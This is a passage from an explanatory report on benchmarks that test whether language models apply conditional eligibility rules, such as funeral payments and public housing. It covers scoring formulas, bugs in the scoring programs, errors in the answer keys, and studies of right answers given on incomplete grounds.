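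Kearney and colleagues scored whether a model treated users alike, not whether its answers were right, so a model that wrongly refused everyone would score as perfectly fair. They had an eligible and an ineligible scenario for every benefit, which is what paired scoring needs, but they didn't report how often a model got both right. They also intended each scenario to contain everything relevant, but some leave out facts needed to decide. One person has "limited income and resources", with no amount. A careful adviser would reply with a condition, but the models had to say "yes" or "no". When the facts leave the answer open, a very small change to the scenario may be enough to change a model's answer.

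### What a sound rewrite needs

A rewrite should change one fact and keep everything else the same. Otherwise nobody can tell which change the model responded to, as Li and colleagues found with their gift cards. Changing one fact can take more than one edit. Ann's scenario mentions her husband twice, so an editor who turns him into her brother must do so in both places, or the scenario contradicts itself. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) had this problem with patients' records. The researchers edited each record so that a model's stated reasons for rejecting the patient from a clinical trial no longer applied, then used a second model to discard invalid edits. On the remaining edits, the best existing system changed its decision only 65.0% of the time, so its stated reasons were often not what determined its decision.

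The editor also has to work out the new version's answer from the source text, because an edit meant to reverse the answer may not do so. Suppose Ann gets Universal Credit, and an editor tries to turn a "yes" into a "no" by saying instead that she has applied for it and is waiting to hear. According to *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)*, she can still claim the payment while she waits, so the answer becomes a "yes" that depends on the outcome of her application.

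It isn't safe to use a language model's rewrites without checking them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to find the smallest change to a case that would reverse their own decision. On a dataset about incomes, their changes reversed the decision only 36.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers and recommend that the dataset's designers make the edits. ConditionalQA used crowd workers but sent each rewrite back for annotation, which was a reasonable safeguard.

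If rewriting a scenario changes the correct answer, the marking instructions have to change too. Li and colleagues removed a constraint from scenarios but left it in the instructions for a GPT-5.4 judge, which then rejected 95 of 96 correct answers. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply, the judge made no mistakes on the same set.

Finally, each pair needs a control, a third version with a change that should not affect the answer. Without it, a model that changes its answer after any edit can appear to understand the rule. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included such controls in a test on rules from law and finance. It made two further versions of each of 250 cases by changing a single fact, which changed the answer in one version and left it the same in the other. Software for checking mathematical proofs confirmed the answers.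 The three model set-ups tested got 54.8% to 58.4% of the original cases right, but got all three versions right in only 38.0% to 47.6% of cases. In 22.8% to 34.0% of cases, the model changed its answer or gave none after the edit that should not have mattered.

An easy control for Ann's scenario would change the illness her husband died of. Changing her brother-in-law's job instead would make a much harder control, which would be fair only if the chatbot had access to the manual.

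## How answers and conditions are scored, and where the scoring fails

After annotators settle the answer key, a program compares each reply with it. A ConditionalQA question can have several right answers, each with its own conditions, so the comparison takes a few steps. Sun and colleagues give these steps as a formula.

The order of answers doesn't matter, so the program tries every possible matching of predicted answers to reference answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each matched pair gets a score s, which is either 0 or 1 for exact match and anything from 0 to 1 for F1. The program adds these scores and divides the total by n, the number of reference answers. A system that finds one of two answers scores 0.5.

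It then applies a penalty, so that systems can't gain by listing every answer they can think of. If the number of predicted answers, m, is greater than n, the program multiplies the score by e^(1 − m/n), where e is about 2.718:

answer score = (sum of s over the matched pairs) / n × penalty

penalty = e^(1 − m/n) if m > n, otherwise 1

A system that predicts two answers to a question with only one gets a penalty factor of e^(−1), or 0.37. If it predicts five answers when there are four, the factor is 0.78. A system that predicts too few answers loses only the marks the missing ones would have earned.

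For the score with conditions, the program multiplies each s by the F1 of the conditions attached to that answer:

s with conditions = s × F1 of the predicted conditions against the reference conditions

The F1 for conditions counts whole page elements, while the F1 for answers counts words. The condition F1 is 1 if neither the prediction nor the answer key has a condition, and 0 if only one of them does. When the guide contains no answer to the question, a system scores 1 if it predicts no answer and 0 if it predicts any answer.

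### Ann's replies scored by hand

The published key for Ann's question has two answers, so n is 2. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work.

| Reply | Answers (EM) | With conditions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Yes", if the funeral is in the UK | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Yes", if the funeral is in the UK; "no", if a close relative is in work | 1 | 1 |
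| "Yes"; "no" | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes", if the funeral is in the UK and she gets certain benefits | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Both answers with their conditions, and a third answer, "maybe" | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A bare "yes" matches one of the two reference answers, so it scores 1/2. It has no conditions and the key has one, so the F1 and the score with conditions are both 0. Adding the condition about the UK raises the F1 to 1 and the score with conditions to 1/2. In the last row, three predictions against two references give a penalty of e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

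The fourth reply contradicts itself and would be useless to Ann, but it gets full marks for its answers, only because the key for her question contains both. On a yes/no question with a single answer, the same reply gets 0.37. A system that gave this reply to all 1,751 yes/no questions, of which 122 have both answers, would average about 0.41, well below the score for always answering "yes".

The fifth reply is the closest to what Ann needs to know under the current rules, but it scores lower than the second because the score measures agreement with the key, and the key is missing the condition about benefits. Precision falls to 1/2, F1 falls to 2/3, and half of that is 0.33.

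Scoring with conditions can also give the same mark to a reply that omits a condition and one that omits the whole answer, as the visa question shows. Only one of the four documents in its key, the tuberculosis test results, has a condition. Suppose one chatbot lists all four documents but doesn't say who needs the test, and another lists only the other three. On answers alone, the first scores 1 and the second 0.75, but with conditions both score 0.75. The first reply deserves a higher mark, because a parent who reads it at least knows that the test exists and can look it up.

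All these calculations assume that the reply is a list of answers with page elements attached, but a chatbot writes sentences. In *Towards leveraging LLMs for Conditional QA*, Hussain, Dakle and colleagues (2023) doubt that matching strings is a fair way to mark generated text. They also tried measures of similarity in meaning, but compared each reply with the question and scenario, not with the reference answer. That can show whether a reply is on topic but not whether it is correct, because "you can claim" and "you can't claim" are about equally on topic. To mark free text, someone has to check it for each condition in turn, and a language model given this task may also overlook a missing condition.

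### Why leaving out conditions can pay

Of the 3,278 questions in ConditionalQA that have an answer, 803, or about a quarter, are conditional. On the rest, a correct answer with a condition attached gets 0 on the score that includes conditions. This penalty favors leaving out a condition when it is unclear whether the answer needs one.

Suppose a system has the right answer, and p is the probability that this answer needs a condition. If it does, the system has a probability q of picking the right one. Naming a condition then earns p × q on average, and leaving it out earns 1 − p. Naming it pays only if

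p > 1 / (1 + q)

Even a system that always picks the right condition should name it only when p is above 50%. If it picks the right condition only half the time, p has to be above 67%. A system that can't tell conditional questions from the others has to use the overall rate of about 25% as p for every question, so its best policy is never to name a condition.

The best-scoring versions of all three systems that Sun and colleagues tested in 2021 gave no conditions. Two of the systems, ETC-pipeline and DocHopper, gave each page element a confidence score and selected the elements above a threshold as conditions. Both got their best overall scores with the threshold at its maximum, where they selected nothing. The third, FiD, writes its answers and conditions as text, so it has no threshold to adjust, but its best version didn't write any conditions either.

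When Sun and colleagues instead tuned DocHopper for the conditional questions alone, its exact-match score with conditions on those questions rose from 3.1 to 5.9 out of 100. Lowering the threshold in this way added so many needless conditions elsewhere that the overall score dropped sharply. (The 3.1 isn't zero because some conditional questions also have answers without conditions, like the passport in the visa example.)

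GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, gave it the relevant sections of each guide and asked for answers and conditions without showing it any examples. It scored 59.5 on answers alone and 23.9 when conditions also counted. FiD scored 44.4 and 35.0, so it did worse than GPT-3.5 on answers alone but better with conditions included. The comparison is rough because FiD's scores come from the test set and GPT-3.5's from the development set.

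Lin and colleagues also point out that no standard score measures the conditions separately from the answers. They calculated one for five ways of prompting GPT-3.5, grouping the questions by the number of conditions in the answer key. Code Prompting, which gives the model the text along with a version written as computer code, had the highest F1 for conditions on questions with at most one condition (87.9) and the lowest on those with three or more (4.0). A method that seldom names conditions would produce this pattern, because most questions in the first group need none.

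The formula gives 0 for either mistake, although a needless condition takes Ann only a few seconds to read and a missing one can leave her with a funeral bill. Carnegie Mellon University's leaderboard helps by listing the conditional questions separately, where FiD's 35.0 falls to 4.7. But a system could improve its score in that column by adding conditions to every answer, so someone choosing a chatbot would need to see the scores for both conditional and unconditional questions.

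### Missing replies and misread numbers

A program applies the formula and averages the results. Xiao and Cai checked ConditionalQA's official scoring program as part of an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether systems can apply written rules. They found that the program leaves a question out of the average if the submitted file has no entry for that question.

They demonstrated this with a file that copied the reference answers to all 285 development questions, which scored 100%. When they deleted one entry, the score stayed at 100%. When they put the entry back with a wrong answer, the score fell to 284/285. So a system could get a perfect score by answering only the questions it was sure of, as long as it answered at least one in each category. If a category has no answers, the scoring program fails with a divide-by-zero error.

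A system abstains by submitting an entry with an empty list of answers, which is different from leaving the entry out. An empty list scores 1 if the guide has no answer and 0 if it has one. A wrong answer also scores 0, so when the guide does answer the question, an unsure system gains nothing by abstaining.

Xiao and Cai then ran three recent models on the 285 questions. They gave each model the whole guide and asked for replies in JSON, a format that programs can read. Some replies were not valid JSON, so no answer was recorded for those questions. The official scoring program skips them, while a corrected one counts them as zero. The table shows the exact-match scores from both programs.

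| Model | Missing entries | Answers, official | Answers, corrected | With conditions, official | With conditions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.63 | 58.63 | 34.64 | 34.64 |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.34 | 47.93 | 38.56 | 35.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.02 | 47.23 | 42.45 | 34.55 |

In the official results, Gemma nearly ties with Haiku on answers and is well ahead on the score that includes conditions. After the correction, Haiku leads by more than ten points on answers, and less than one point separates the three models on the score that includes conditions.

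The corrected scores combine errors in reading the guide with errors in formatting the reply, so a model that scores badly because it fails at JSON might still give good advice in a chat. But skipping questions with badly formatted replies means comparing models on different sets of questions, and a model could benefit if its formatting tended to fail on the hard ones. Xiao and Cai mention a third option, rejecting incomplete files. They also rescored eight prediction files published with the original Code Prompting paper. All eight were complete and their scores did not change, so the audit doesn't show that the fault inflated any published result.

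In the table, needless conditions also still appear to lower current models' scores. Haiku loses 24.0 points when conditions count. Only 63 of the 285 questions are conditional, so even if Haiku had answered all 63 correctly and missed every condition, those questions would explain at most 22.1 points of the loss. The rest must come from conditions that Haiku attached to answers that need none, according to the key. These needless conditions probably explain much more of the loss, because Haiku is unlikely to have answered all 63 correctly. If its answers were equally accurate on both kinds of question, deleting every condition it wrote would have raised its score from 34.6 to about 46.

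An unexpected score can also be a sign of a fault in the set-up. Hussain and colleagues trained UL2, a Google language model, to give answers with conditions. It scored 0.45 out of 1 on answers and 0.00 on answers with conditions. They attributed the 0.00 to the model never writing conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of their questions were deterministic, and an answer without conditions keeps its full score on those. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the way they converted UL2's output for the scoring program.

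The largest scoring error found in the audit concerns tax. In LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, one task is to calculate how much tax someone owes, and answers within about 10% of the reference are accepted. The scoring program deletes decimal points before it reads the amount, so it read one model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong, although the correct answer was $259,487. Xiao and Cai fixed this and a second fault that had prevented any answer from getting credit when the tax owed was zero. When the same replies were rescored, the number of accepted answers for each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

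### Errors in the answer keys

Even a faultless scoring program can mark a good reply wrong if the answer key is wrong. In the narrower of the two questions about her grievance meeting, Lucy asks who can come "other than a colleague and her trade union representative". Xiao and Cai conclude that the right answer is a family member and a Citizens Advice Bureau worker, without the condition about HR policy.

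The key still lists all four companions. It attaches the HR condition to the Citizens Advice worker but not to the family member, although the guidance treats them alike. A chatbot that gives exactly the answer that Xiao and Cai support matches two of the four reference answers, so it scores 0.5. When conditions are also scored, the family member still matches but the Citizens Advice worker doesn't, so the score is 0.25. A chatbot that ignored the words "other than" and listed all four, with the HR condition only on the Citizens Advice worker, would score 1 both with and without conditions.

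Another item has an unconditional answer that the guidance doesn't support. An employer announces 25 redundancies "without bothering to run a full consultation", and an employee asks whether it is OK not to hold one. The answer key is "yes", so a chatbot that replied "no" would get 0, even though the guide says employers "should always consult employees in a redundancy situation" and warns that redundancies without consultation "will almost certainly be unfair".

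But Xiao and Cai don't replace the "yes" with a "no". The employer didn't hold a full consultation but may have held a partial one, and that might be enough. The rules on collective consultation also depend on the timing of the redundancies and where the employees work, and the scenario doesn't specify either. The best reply would probably explain what the employer must do and ask about these facts, but the key doesn't allow for such a reply.

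They also rejected some suspected errors after looking more closely. In one item, someone asks whether they can request permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, and the answer key has "yes" without conditions. Xiao and Cai left the answer alone, although the guide sets time limits and other procedural requirements, because the question is about asking for permission, not about getting it or winning the appeal. In another item, a reviewer had proposed changing "yes" to "no" because only a court can appoint a deputy, a person who makes decisions for someone else, but the court can still appoint the person the user has in mind.

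The line between a condition and a procedural detail is hard to draw consistently. The key does treat a deadline as a condition in the question about cutting down a tree, but there the user asks whether they can "still" appeal after 20 days, so the deadline is the point of the question. Annotators with hundreds of guides to read won't always notice such a difference. Some of the conditions Haiku lost marks for including may therefore belong in the key.

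This audit shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Xiao and Cai compared the answers with the guidance for only 41 ConditionalQA items. They took 24 at regular intervals from the questions with a single, unconditional yes/no answer, and added 17 because they had particular suspicions about them or wanted comparisons. Language models helped with the reading, and no expert in benefits or employment law took part. Items that the audit didn't flag may still be wrong. The leaderboard depends on the answers to the test questions, which outsiders can't check because they are unpublished.

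ShARC's answer key allows only one response to each item, and its errors are of a different kind. In the pair of development items with identical inputs, someone who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing asks, "Do I qualify for this benefit program?" One requirement is to be Native American. The keyed response is to ask about this in one item and "No" in the other. The second item has a note saying that the person is not Native American, but this note is not given to the system.

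A system that always gives the same response to the same input must get one of the two wrong. Asking seems more natural, since the visible text doesn't settle the matter, but Xiao and Cai don't choose between the two. The effect on scores is tiny, because they found only one other such group, in the training set, and none among the 8,276 test items.

Keys based on unstated assumptions seem to be a much bigger problem. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* describes a system that uses a Llama 3 model to turn a rule into yes/no questions joined by "and" and "or". The researchers examined 160 of the 470 development items it got wrong, and judged that its response could be considered correct in 36% of those they examined. For example, one rule covers tax exemptions for items sold to charity, and the system often asked, "Are you selling the item to an eligible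 charity?" The scenarios didn't include this information, but the key was based on the answer being yes, so the question counted as an error every time.

If the same share held for all 470 errors, about 170 would be defensible, and the system's accuracy would rise from 79% to about 86%. The researchers may have been generous because they were judging their own system. Still, the charity example clearly shows that a system can lose marks on ShARC for not assuming a fact. A developer who trained a chatbot to match this answer key would be teaching it to make such assumptions, which is one of the main forms of the failure that the benchmark could help detect.

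### Right responses without the rule

Systems can also gain unearned marks on ShARC by using surface patterns that let them guess the response without understanding the rule. Verma and colleagues found two such patterns besides the match with the user's last reply and the tendency to ask about requirements in order. Another clarifying question becomes less likely with each one already asked, and when there is no scenario and no earlier dialogue, the response is "irrelevant" in two thirds of the training items.

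Their short program turns these patterns into three instructions. If there is no scenario or dialogue and the question shares few words with the rule, the program outputs "irrelevant". Otherwise, if the rule has more clauses than the dialogue has questions, it outputs a question about the next clause. If not, it repeats the user's last reply as the final answer.

For the rule on Statutory Maternity Leave, the program asks about employment and then about notice, and repeats the reply about notice as its answer. That answer is correct whether the reply is "yes" or "no". The program fails at only one of the five points in the dialogue tree, when the applicant says she isn't an employee and it asks about notice anyway. The rule requires both conditions, but the program would also get four points right if the rule required only one, because it doesn't check whether the clauses are joined by "and"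 or "or", which can decide whether an applicant qualifies.

On the development set, the program chose the right type of response 63.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% to 68.6% for three neural models of the time. To test whether those models relied on the same patterns, Verma and colleagues shuffled the earlier questions and replies in about a fifth of the items. The models' accuracy fell by 4.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Some of that fall may be because shuffling also creates odd conversations, in which the adviser keeps asking questions after a "no" has settled the matter.

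The same models scored 2.1 to 8.6 points lower on the original items after retraining on a version of the data with weaker patterns, so at least part of their earlier scores probably came from the patterns. Verma and colleagues accept that the patterns also occur in real conversations, where the last reply often decides the answer. A chatbot that relied on the patterns would often be right, but it would be wrong for people whose first reply had already ruled them out.

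ShARC scores the wording of clarifying questions separately, using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a question shares with the reference. The program writes its questions by putting "Are you" before a clause and a question mark after it, so they are often ungrammatical. It still scored 47.6, slightly above all three neural models.

The official BLEU score also has much the same fault as ConditionalQA's average. It covers only the items where both the key and the system have a question, so failing to ask a necessary question doesn't affect the score. A system that asked one perfectly worded question in the whole test could score 100. Verma and colleagues also calculated a more lenient BLEU score that accepts alternative questions for some items. BiSon, one of the three neural models, scored 54.1 on that version, but only 14.3 once they counted the missing questions.

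## What models score, and how often right answers lack their grounds

Sun and colleagues tested three systems on ConditionalQA in 2021, and FiD did best. Its scores are now out of date. Sun and colleagues also had people answer 80 of the questions, and the human scores are still useful for judging newer models. The table shows exact-match scores out of 100.

| Questions | FiD, answers | FiD, with conditions | People, answers | People, with conditions |
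|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 64.2 | 48.0 | 91.4 | 82.3 |
| Answered with text from the guide | 25.2 | 22.5 | 72.6 | 62.8 |
| Conditional | 45.2 | 4.7 | 74.7 | 48.3 |
| All | 44.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 73.3 |

FiD's 64.2 on yes/no questions is only two points better than always answering "yes". Some of the 2021 systems' weakness came from technical limits that current models don't have. ETC-pipeline could take in 4,096 tokens at once, less than half of the longest guide, so it looked for answers one section at a time and couldn't combine a rule with an exception in a later section. ETC-pipeline and DocHopper could also give only one answer per question, so they could get at most half marks on a question like Ann's.

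When conditions were counted, FiD and the people lost almost the same number of points overall, 9.4 and 9.3, but for different reasons. FiD's best version never wrote a condition, so it lost points only on conditional questions. It lost 40.5 points on these, which are about 23% of the questions, so the overall loss comes to about 9.5 points. People lost 26.4 points on the conditional questions, which accounts for about 6 of their 9.3 points if their sample had the usual share of these questions. The other 3 must then come from conditions they added to answers that needed none according to the key.

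### What the human scores say about the task

When people answered a conditional question correctly, the conditions they gave often differed from those in the answer key. Dividing their score with conditions counted (48.3) by their score for answers alone (74.7) suggests that the conditions on their correct answers matched the key with an average F1 of about 0.65. The same calculation for FiD gives 0.10, which comes entirely from answers that need no condition.

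Some of the disagreement may come from the people's lack of training and some from mistakes in the key. The score of 48.3 is also imprecise, because a random sample of 80 questions would include about 19 conditional ones, and each of those moves the score by about five points.

Still, 48.3 seems a more realistic target than 100 for a chatbot that gets instructions and a few examples, as the people did. A system trained on the dataset's 2,338 training questions could score higher partly by learning the annotators' habits, but learning those habits would not make it more useful to Ann.

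### FiD's errors

Sun and colleagues checked 200 of FiD's predictions by hand and found that partial answers were the most common type of error, at 24.5% of all errors. When asked what a traveller will not need to repeat for each trip, for example, FiD gave only the microchip and missed the rabies vaccination. In another 14.4% of errors, the answer was right but the conditions were wrong. In one case, FiD answered that a business could still send simpler accounts as a "micro-entity" but left out the condition about the size of its balance sheet.

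In these two groups, which make up 39% of the errors, the reply may contain nothing false. FiD probably overlooked conditions more often than the 14.4% suggests, because a "yes" that should have been a "no" counts as a wrong answer even when an overlooked condition caused it. Wrong yes/no answers made up 19.5% of the errors. Most of the rest were wrong dates, amounts or other text (29.6%), and answers to questions that the guide doesn't answer (7.6%).

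### More recent scores on ConditionalQA

Nobody seems to have published ConditionalQA scores, with or without conditions, for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest available scores come from Xiao and Cai's audit, in which all three models scored about 35 with conditions after the correction for missing replies.

FiD got the same score in 2021, but this doesn't mean that models have made no progress. FiD had trained on the dataset and wrote no conditions, whereas the newer models lost points for writing conditions that aren't in the answer key. The two scores also come from different questions, FiD's from the test set and the audit's from the development set.

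*KGCaRe* tested four older models, and GPT-4o did best. It scored 59.2 overall and 48.2 on conditional questions with the text of the guide in its prompt, compared with 34.7 and 14.8 with the question alone. Both set-ups used the same questions and metric, so the comparison is sound. It suggests that a model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for the guide when the answer depends on conditions.

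These scores can't be compared directly with the audit's, so they don't show whether GPT-4o, at 59.2, is better than Haiku 5.5, a much newer model whose answers scored 58.6 in the audit. *KGCaRe* uses a form of F1, while the audit uses exact match. That choice can change a score by several points. For example, FiD's answers score 44.4 on exact match and 50.8 on F1. The prompts also differed, and *KGCaRe* leaves out the 14 development questions that have no answer. Including them would have put GPT-4o between 56 and 61, depending on how often it abstained.

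### Right answers with incomplete grounds

Even a fair comparison of answers would miss cases where a model is right for the wrong reason. Suppose Ann is burying her husband in Jamaica, and his brother has a job. A chatbot that replies "no, because his brother is in work" would get full marks if the answer key contained only "no". But the brother's job doesn't matter when the claimant is the surviving partner. The same reasoning would produce a wrong "no" for a widow on Universal Credit who was arranging a funeral in Leeds.

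In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers have flawed or incomplete reasoning behind them. They gave six open-weight models a question, the facts of a case and the relevant rules, and collected 16 responses to each prompt. They then examined the reasoning each model wrote before its final answer. The benchmark has four tracks. The policy track takes 94 cases from ConditionalQA, and the regulation track takes 132 from ShARC. The other two cover contracts and the rules for trading basketball players.

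A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first listed the claims in the reasoning, with instructions not to fill gaps or correct mistakes. A program then compared the claims with the grounds that the case requires. The reasoning counts as complete only if it passes five checks:

- Rule use: each judgement relies on the rule that governs it.
- Condition: the reasoning judges every required condition correctly, including any that the facts leave open.
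- Evidence: the facts supplied support each judgement. "She is a widow, so she probably gets Universal Credit" would fail.
- Aggregation: the reasoning combines all the conditions in the right way, for instance by requiring both a qualifying benefit and a funeral in an eligible place.
- Outcome: the final answer is correct.

The next table shows the results for all four tracks together. The last column is the share of right answers with incomplete grounds.

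| Model | Right answers | Right answers with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |
| Average | 69.4% | 40.2% |

The two DeepSeek models, which got fewer than half of the answers right, raise the average share of right answers with incomplete grounds. Without them it would be about 29%. None of the six models is among the strongest available, and the share may be lower for stronger ones, but within the table it levels off as accuracy rises. Qwen3.5-27B gets more answers right than Qwen3.5-9B, yet about a quarter of each model's right answers have incomplete grounds.

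In one case from the regulation track, a benefit depends on whether a veteran received treatment for a disability and was likely to be discharged because of it. The applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg, but the facts don't mention treatment or discharge. The model's reasoning included "He lost a leg, likely discharged." Its final answer, that the evidence was insufficient, was still right because the information about treatment was missing too. If the applicant had added that their father received treatment, the same assumption about discharge could have led to a wrong "yes". An ordinary benchmark would mark the response as correct even though it contains an assumed fact, one of the listed failures.

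Zhao and colleagues report separate figures for the two tracks on official guidance, based on a sample of 720 responses that three legal professionals also reviewed. Among the right answers in the policy track, 43.0% had incomplete grounds according to the automatic labels and 41.9% according to the reviewers. In the regulation track, the figures were 33.3% and 33.1%. The reviewers could see the required grounds, so their agreement with the automatic labels shows that the program applied the standard much as people would, but not that the standard is right. The figures are rough because the sample covers only 18 policy cases and 27 regulation cases.

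The checks in the policy track treat the answer as a single judgement and test whether the stated grounds support it, so the policy figure doesn't measure how often models leave out ConditionalQA's conditions. The regulation track comes closer to measuring that, because the model must separately judge each of the one to seven conditions in a case. In both tracks the prompt contains the relevant facts and rules, so the model doesn't have to find an exception in a long guide. A chatbot that has to search for its sources could do worse.

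### Short arguments that count as incomplete

Zhao and colleagues point out that a short argument can justify an answer and still fail their checks. In one contract case, one contradicted condition was enough for a "no". The model judged all three conditions correctly but mentioned only the contradicted one in its conclusion, so it failed the aggregation check. Similarly, "no, because the funeral is in Jamaica" gives a sufficient reason to refuse Ann, even if the answer never mentions her benefits.

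Without the aggregation check, the average share of right answers with incomplete grounds falls from 40.2% to 35.7%. Some short arguments still count as incomplete, because the check on conditions requires a judgement on each one. But only 391 of the 4,187 right answers with incomplete grounds left out a required condition, while 1,237 judged one wrongly. The most common fault, in about 45% of cases, was a judgement that didn't rely on the required rule. Short arguments therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap.

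These counts also suggest that a model given a short set of rules misapplies conditions more often than it forgets them. But the counts describe only the model's reasoning, and a chatbot can consider a condition there and still leave it out of the answer that Ann reads.

### Asking for complete grounds, and checking for them

Asking models for complete grounds helped only slightly on average. Zhao and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, one for free prose and one for a structured form. Both told the model to cover every condition, the applicable rules, the supporting evidence and how these lead to the decision. The average share of right answers with incomplete grounds fell from 40.1% to 38.1% with the prose instructions and to 38.8% with the form. The largest improvement was 4.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B, but for the larger DeepSeek model the share rose by more than two points with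 both sets of instructions. A reminder to be thorough doesn't help much because the models still have to work out which conditions matter.

Another approach is to have a second model check the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 automatic evaluators, 15 of them language models given detailed marking instructions and three of them models built to score responses. They measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen response with complete grounds higher than a randomly chosen one with incomplete grounds, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect evaluator gets 100%.

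GPT-6.1 Sol was the best evaluator across all responses, scoring 70.5%. But a wrong answer always counts as incomplete, so an evaluator can score fairly well just by spotting wrong answers. Among right answers only, the best score was 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.0%. No evaluator exceeded 56% on the policy track or 60% on the regulation track. Three of the language models rated the response about the veteran as 90%, 90% and 98% likely to have complete grounds.

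Errors in the labels could lower these scores, since the reviewers disagreed with the automatic labels on about 13% of responses. But some of the faults were detectable, since a model that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own labels reached 69.2% among right answers. Even that model missed about two thirds of the incomplete ones at the threshold they chose. An agency that asked a second chatbot to approve the first one's reasoning would therefore catch few of these faults.

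### Correct explanations that leave people without a remedy

The reply "no, because the funeral is in Jamaica" justifies the refusal, but if Ann also gets no qualifying benefit, she could move the funeral to Leeds, claim again and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how often models give true explanations like this that leave out another reason for the refusal.

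His main example is a family that applies for public housing in the US. Their net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and they own a home they could live in. Either fact rules them out. Gemma-4-12B cited the right regulation but gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal. If the family brought their assets under the limit and applied again, the housing authority would still refuse them because of the home.

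Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing some of the facts it mentions, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. It passes only if it mentions at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. In Ann's case there are two such reasons, that the funeral is in Jamaica and that she gets none of the four listed benefits. The lack of benefits counts as a single reason because any one of the four would be enough. An explanation that mentions Jamaica and Pension Credit would pass, but one that mentions all four benefits and not Jamaica would fail. Unmet requirements are therefore separate reasons for a refusal when a guide joins them with "and", but a single reason when they are alternatives joined with "or".

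To measure this exactly, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover US public housing, food assistance and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. He drew 420 refusals, half of them with two or more reasons, gave 20 models the rules, the facts and the decision, and asked them to explain each refusal. Another model then listed the facts that each of the 141,750 explanations gave as reasons, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. When Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations himself, his verdicts matched the automated ones on 95% of them.

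The share of recourse-valid explanations falls as the number of independent reasons rises:

| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models here are three Claude models and two GPT-6 models. On all the refusals that Arunkumar selected because they had several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse-valid explanations, which leave the person a way to reverse the refusal, 99% of the time. Gemma-3-12B did so 23% of the time, although 88% of its explanations named a reason that applied. Across the 20 models, naming a true reason had almost no relation to giving a recourse-valid explanation. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the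 person without a way to reverse the refusal.

Arunkumar also tested language models as judges and found that the wording of the question made a large difference. When he asked whether the reasons were true, GPT-6 Luna's ratings separated recourse-valid explanations from the others with an AUROC of only 62%. When he asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, its AUROC was 97%. On that question, Gemma-4-31B reached 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A strong judge may do better with one concrete question about what would happen next than with the five abstract requirements that evaluators in Zhao and colleagues' test had to apply at once. Developers would still need cases with known answers to find out which judges are strong enough.

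Instructions also helped more here. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The gain was only one or two points in Zhao and colleagues' test, probably because those models were already reasoning at length and the instructions had to improve the reasoning itself. Most of Arunkumar's open models, by contrast, had reasoning switched off and were asked for two to four sentences, so they often stopped after one reason even when they could list more.

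The two tests also differ on what counts as a good explanation. Arunkumar counts 23% of the recourse-valid explanations as incomplete. An explanation can tell someone what to change without giving every ground for the decision. Ann, for example, could act on "you need a qualifying benefit, such as Pension Credit, and the funeral can't be in Jamaica". That explanation would be less useful if she were too young to claim Pension Credit, because it names no other benefit.

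A recourse-valid explanation can still contain bad advice, because it only has to mention the right facts, not say how to change them. Arunkumar therefore also had the program apply the changes that the explanations proposed. Three small open models, asked to tell the person exactly what would need to change, proposed a usable change in 81% to 86% of their explanations, but applying it reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21%. Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weren't included in this test, so their 99% may overstate how often their advice would work.

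All these refusals are deterministic answers, since the facts fully settle them. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model states open conditions before someone applies. The programs also reduce each set of rules to ten facts or fewer and count every combination equally, so the results don't show how many real applicants would be refused for several reasons.

Some refusals can't be remedied because they rest on facts the applicant can't change, such as their age or a past conviction that permanently bars them from public housing. Such facts are enough to rule the applicant out in 86% of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons. The most useful reply to these applicants is that nothing they can change would help, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether models give it.

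## Why language models leave conditions out

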